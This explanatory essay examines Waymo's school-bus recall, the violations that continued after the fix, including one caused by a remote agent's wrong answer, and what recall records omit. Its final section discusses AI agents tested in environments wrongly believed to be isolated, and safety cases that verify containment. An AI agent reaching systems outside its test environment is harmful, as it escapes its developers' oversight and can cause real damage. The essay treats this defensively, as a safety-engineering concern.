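| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm is back in. Waymo's field monitoring picks up the event, later identified as the first known case. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a software change. |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports. |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the change outside the normal schedule. |
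| November 5–17 | Waymo installs it in stages on all affected cars. |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decides on a recall. |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report for 3,067 vehicles. |

Field monitoring caught the first case about a week after the release had spread through the fleet, and every car had the new software eight weeks later. Waymo filed the recall report after that, so the recall itself changed nothing on the road.

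Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions. The recheck is the least documented step. Waymo wrote that it installed the change "following successful validation", but the recall report doesn't give the number of tests or the criterion for success.

The investigation also covered more than the fault in the recall report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the subject as traffic violations around school buses. The incident that prompted it was in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. The recall report, by contrast, covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again.

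### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on November 5 that the updates were in place, but by November 20 the district had counted five more violations. Some of these may have involved cars without the new software, since installation lasted until November 17. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

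That explanation does not work for the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total for the school year to 24. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed and that some cars did not stop for the buses at all.

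The violation on January 12 had a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs it from video. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to remote assistance, whose staff advise cars in unclear situations, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

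The November software change may have worked as designed that morning, because the car stopped and waited until a person gave it false information. The assumption that remote agents answer such questions correctly failed. Van Lamsweerde would call this assumption an expectation about people, and software that only changes how the car ranks its priorities cannot enforce it. NHTSA had asked about this weakness almost six weeks earlier, in its information request of December 3, which told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed.

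A test in a parking lot was unlikely to reveal the problem unless it included the remote agents and the conditions under which they work. The developers would have needed to test the agents as part of the system.

By the autumn of 2026, NHTSA was asking whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of November 9, describes a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the remedy complete. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes" of these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety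 violations* (2026).

So the first repair did not end the violations, although it may have removed the cause it targeted. If Waymo's statement is right, later changes helped more.

### Restricting the cars during the repair

While developers look for a cause, they can take the dangerous situation out of the operational design domain. In November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to do this by not driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day. The district's transport director said that the company "disagreed".

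In 2026, after problems in construction zones, Waymo's safety committee limited freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). Waymo decided on a recall on June 8, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25.

The two cases differ in how much a restriction would disrupt service, as well as in risk. A taxi can often take another road instead of a freeway, but it can avoid school hours only by staying parked. A less disruptive restriction might have been to keep every car stationary near a school bus until the bus drove off, regardless of any software output or remote agent's decision. This would have blocked some traffic and required the cars to detect school buses reliably.

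### What the records leave out

None of these counts shows how often a Waymo car that meets a stopped school bus passes it illegally. Calculating that rate requires the number of stopped buses the cars met. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle.

Without it, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Waymo's 24 citations seem few beside the more than 7,000 that Austin issued to vehicles of all kinds, but its cars are also a small part of the city's traffic. A police assistant chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received one citation did not receive a second, which makes Waymo look unusually likely to repeat the violation. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a whole fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does.

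The finding that most incidents came after the remedy has a similar problem. The faulty release was widespread for about two months before the last car received the change, and almost a year then passed before the recall query. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet met 10,000 stopped buses in the first period and passed 12 of them, then met 60,000 in the second and passed 18. Most of the incidents would have happened after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. The later incidents show that the problem remained, but not that the software change was useless.

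Waymo's statement about citations also calls for caution. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and not every district has cameras on all its buses. Waymo's spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure is relevant to overall risk, but it doesn't show how the cars behave near a school bus, where a child may step into the road because traffic is supposed to have stopped.

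Recall reports also come from the manufacturer, and they cover only faults that reached the road and that somebody noticed. They omit faults that engineers found in simulation and repaired before release. A high number of recalls alone does not show whether a company has a poor design process or good field monitoring.

### When the test itself can do harm

A delivery vehicle that crashes in a simulator hurts nobody, so its developers can repeat the loop as often as they like. Developers of general-purpose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running code and operating other software, have similarly relied on testing them in computer environments that are supposed to be isolated from everything else. In 2026, developers disclosed that they had wrongly believed some of these environments were isolated.

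The failed assumption was that nothing an agent did during a test could affect systems outside the test. This assumption is about the test rather than the agent's design, so repairing the agent would not make it true. As long as it is false, each further round of testing can cause the harm the tests are meant to prevent.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before developers continue frontier training runs, which produce their most capable models. In the car industry, a safety case usually supports a decision to put a vehicle on the road. A safety case for a training run would also have to cover the period before release, and one of its central claims would be that the system is isolated from outside connections. A configuration file that lists the permitted connections would be weak evidence of isolation, because it only records what the developers intended. They would also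 need to test the barrier itself and monitor for outside connections without relying on the same configuration.
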